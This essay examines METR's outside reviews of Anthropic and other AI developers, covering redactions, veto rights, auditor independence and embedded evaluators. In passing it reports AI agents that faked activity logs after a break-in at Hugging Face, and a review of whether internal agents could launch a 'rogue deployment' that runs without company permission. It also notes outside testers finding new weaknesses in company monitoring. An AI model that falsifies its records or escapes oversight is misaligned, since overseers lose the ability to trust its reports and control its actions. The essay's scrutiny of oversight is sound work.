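METR's reasoning matters more to outsiders than its verdict. Safeguards and good training might also protect people from the next model, but limited ability won't if that model is more capable. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic might expect the same verdict next year, but METR's reasons suggest that they shouldn't.

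The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good safety reason to withhold the examples, but the redactions also made the company look better, and METR told the public so.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

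The November work was much more thorough. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and how employees used AI.

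Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

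Outsiders can dispute much of this. METR reported, for instance, that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Someone who thinks the earlier scores were too low has reason to believe the speed-up is smaller, and can say so without access to confidential information.

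METR found other evidence more useful than the benchmark scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, and they printed a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

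This is a serious reason. If Anthropic has found ways to use AI that double the pace of its research, describing them could help every competitor go faster, including careless ones. A company would also want to keep such methods secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR noted that it was difficult even to describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

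The redactions make it hard to settle what should happen next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's work that nobody has observed a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz adds that, by a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, though the estimates could be wrong. What should happen next depends heavily on whether METR was right that there were no bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Other researchers could have tried those interpretations if they had been able to read the evidence.

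The private material also changed METR's opinion of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

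Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's review contributed to the change.

### What a reviewer needs in order to stand in for the public

In these reviews, METR worked under conditions that changed each time, and the conditions determine how much an outsider can conclude from its agreement.

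| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff interview | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of testing, among other evidence | Review and editing | METR approved the edited text |
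| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction | Removed most of the best evidence |

A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can find bad arguments but not missing facts. METR learned about the training pressure in 2025 because it could ask questions. Developers have a reason to limit access, since anyone who holds their secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

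METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September, to see whether the model would dramatically speed up the company's AI research and whether AI had already done so. METR did not check whether Anthropic was following its own policy or whether the model was misaligned. A customer who hears that "METR evaluated Opus 5.5" could easily assume it had checked both. Reviewers should be able to choose the questions, or at least publish a list of the important ones they weren't asked.

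Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can displease a developer without running short of money. METR is in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat who depended on fees from the plants they inspected.

METR still faces some pressure when it refuses a fee, because its reputation and much of its research depend on access that companies don't have to give. Anthropic picked METR for these reviews, and a developer that dislikes a reviewer's findings can pick a friendlier one next time. Anthropic hasn't done that so far. METR criticized its argument in May, and by October Anthropic had given METR more access than before. But METR agreed in every case that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens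 when a reviewer concludes that a model the company badly wants to release is too dangerous.

A developer's power to veto the publication of outside reviews does harm even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose a reviewer writes ten reviews, four of them unfavorable, and the developer blocks two of the unfavorable ones. Outsiders see six favorable reviews out of eight and believe the reviewer is satisfied 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

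In March 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was working on one, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wrote that it wanted companies' future checks to cover only redactions. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Edits are harder for outsiders to notice than a veto because the final text doesn't show what the first draft said.

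In November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Such a disclosure reveals none of the developer's secrets. From it, readers of the November assessment know that most of the support for METR's conclusion is in material they can't see. Otherwise they might have supposed that the benchmark scores were METR's main evidence, and a critic who found a flaw in the scores might have thought that the whole conclusion was unsupported.

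Access and freedom to publish can partly make up for one another. METR's October 2026 review is easier to check because METR could publish everything it wanted to say, although it had little access. Its November conclusion is probably better informed because it had a great deal of access, but it could publish little of the best evidence. To get both, outsiders depend on a developer allowing wide access and narrow redactions at once. Anthropic came closest to this with the pilot report in 2025, when its models were less capable and it had less to hide from competitors.

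### Reviews of several companies and of one incident

METR has also tried reviewing several developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the AI agents they use internally. The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it very robust.

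The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR stated that, except where noted, it knew of no redacted information from any of them that was important to its conclusions. That is a much stronger assurance than it could give in November about Anthropic alone. The subject may partly explain the difference, since evidence about whether agents might misbehave would help a competitor less than evidence about how a company does its research.

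After the break-in at Hugging Face two months later, METR carried out what it called a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR found the faked activity logs during this investigation.

In the spring, METR had to estimate what agents might do across four companies, and people could reasonably disagree with its estimate. After the break-in, it could study what particular agents had done. An investigation like that can produce firmer findings, but only about one event and only after the harm. Outsiders learn little from it about the company's other models, or about whether its competitors have had a similar failure that nobody has discovered.

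The faked logs are a problem for all outside reviewers, because most of the methods recommended in earlier sections, such as asking for the record behind a claim, assume that the records are accurate. If a model can alter them, they may mislead even a reviewer with complete access, as well as the developer. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as they protect their most important security systems.

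Reviewers can also test a company's monitoring directly. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and reported in March 2026 that several of the weaknesses found were new. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that three weeks of similar work at OpenAI had also revealed new weaknesses. Each company's internal reviewers had presumably approved its monitoring, but in both cases outsiders found problems that the company's own staff had missed. This doesn't show that the monitoring is useless, because a determined expert can find flaws in almost any security system.

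### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not competitors followed.

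Continuing access would solve some of the problems with METR's earlier reviews. Reviewers who arrive when the risk report is ready see what the company has chosen to write up, but if they were there all year, they could notice a failed test in March and ask in August why it isn't in the report. Embedded evaluators could also look at models that the company never releases, which outsiders otherwise hear about only if the developer tells them.

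Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

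Anthropic announced the first details a month later, on October 15. Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (in Japanese). Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work. It cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

These terms address part of the criticism. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress an unfavorable verdict. Its staff and AI agents still produce far more work than six people could read, although the six could check a random sample. The social ties also remain, and while METR was right to disclose them, disclosure doesn't remove a bias. A developer could reduce the problem by embedding a second team from a different organization, ideally one whose staff don't share an office building or a circle of friends with the first team.

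Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, because the law put them there. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. If it did, people would ask what METR had found, but a company that expected a very damaging report might do so anyway. Embedded evaluators also can't stop a release. They can only tell the public, and whoever can stop it, that something is wrong.

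A company without a veto may still be able to redact what its evaluators publish. In the November assessment, published three weeks after the announcement, METR could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Outsiders would then get an honest verdict from people who had seen nearly everything, without enough evidence to dispute it. This is much better than hearing the verdict from the company, but it still requires deferring to METR. Whether METR deserves that deference depends on facts outsiders can observe, such as whether it criticizes the companies it evaluates and whether its predictions turn out to be right.

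The six companies that promised independent audits at the White House in September will each have to agree on similar terms with their auditors. If they publish only the auditor's name and conclusion, outsiders won't know whether the auditor spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data or read a single report, or who had final approval of the text. Publishing the terms would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers.
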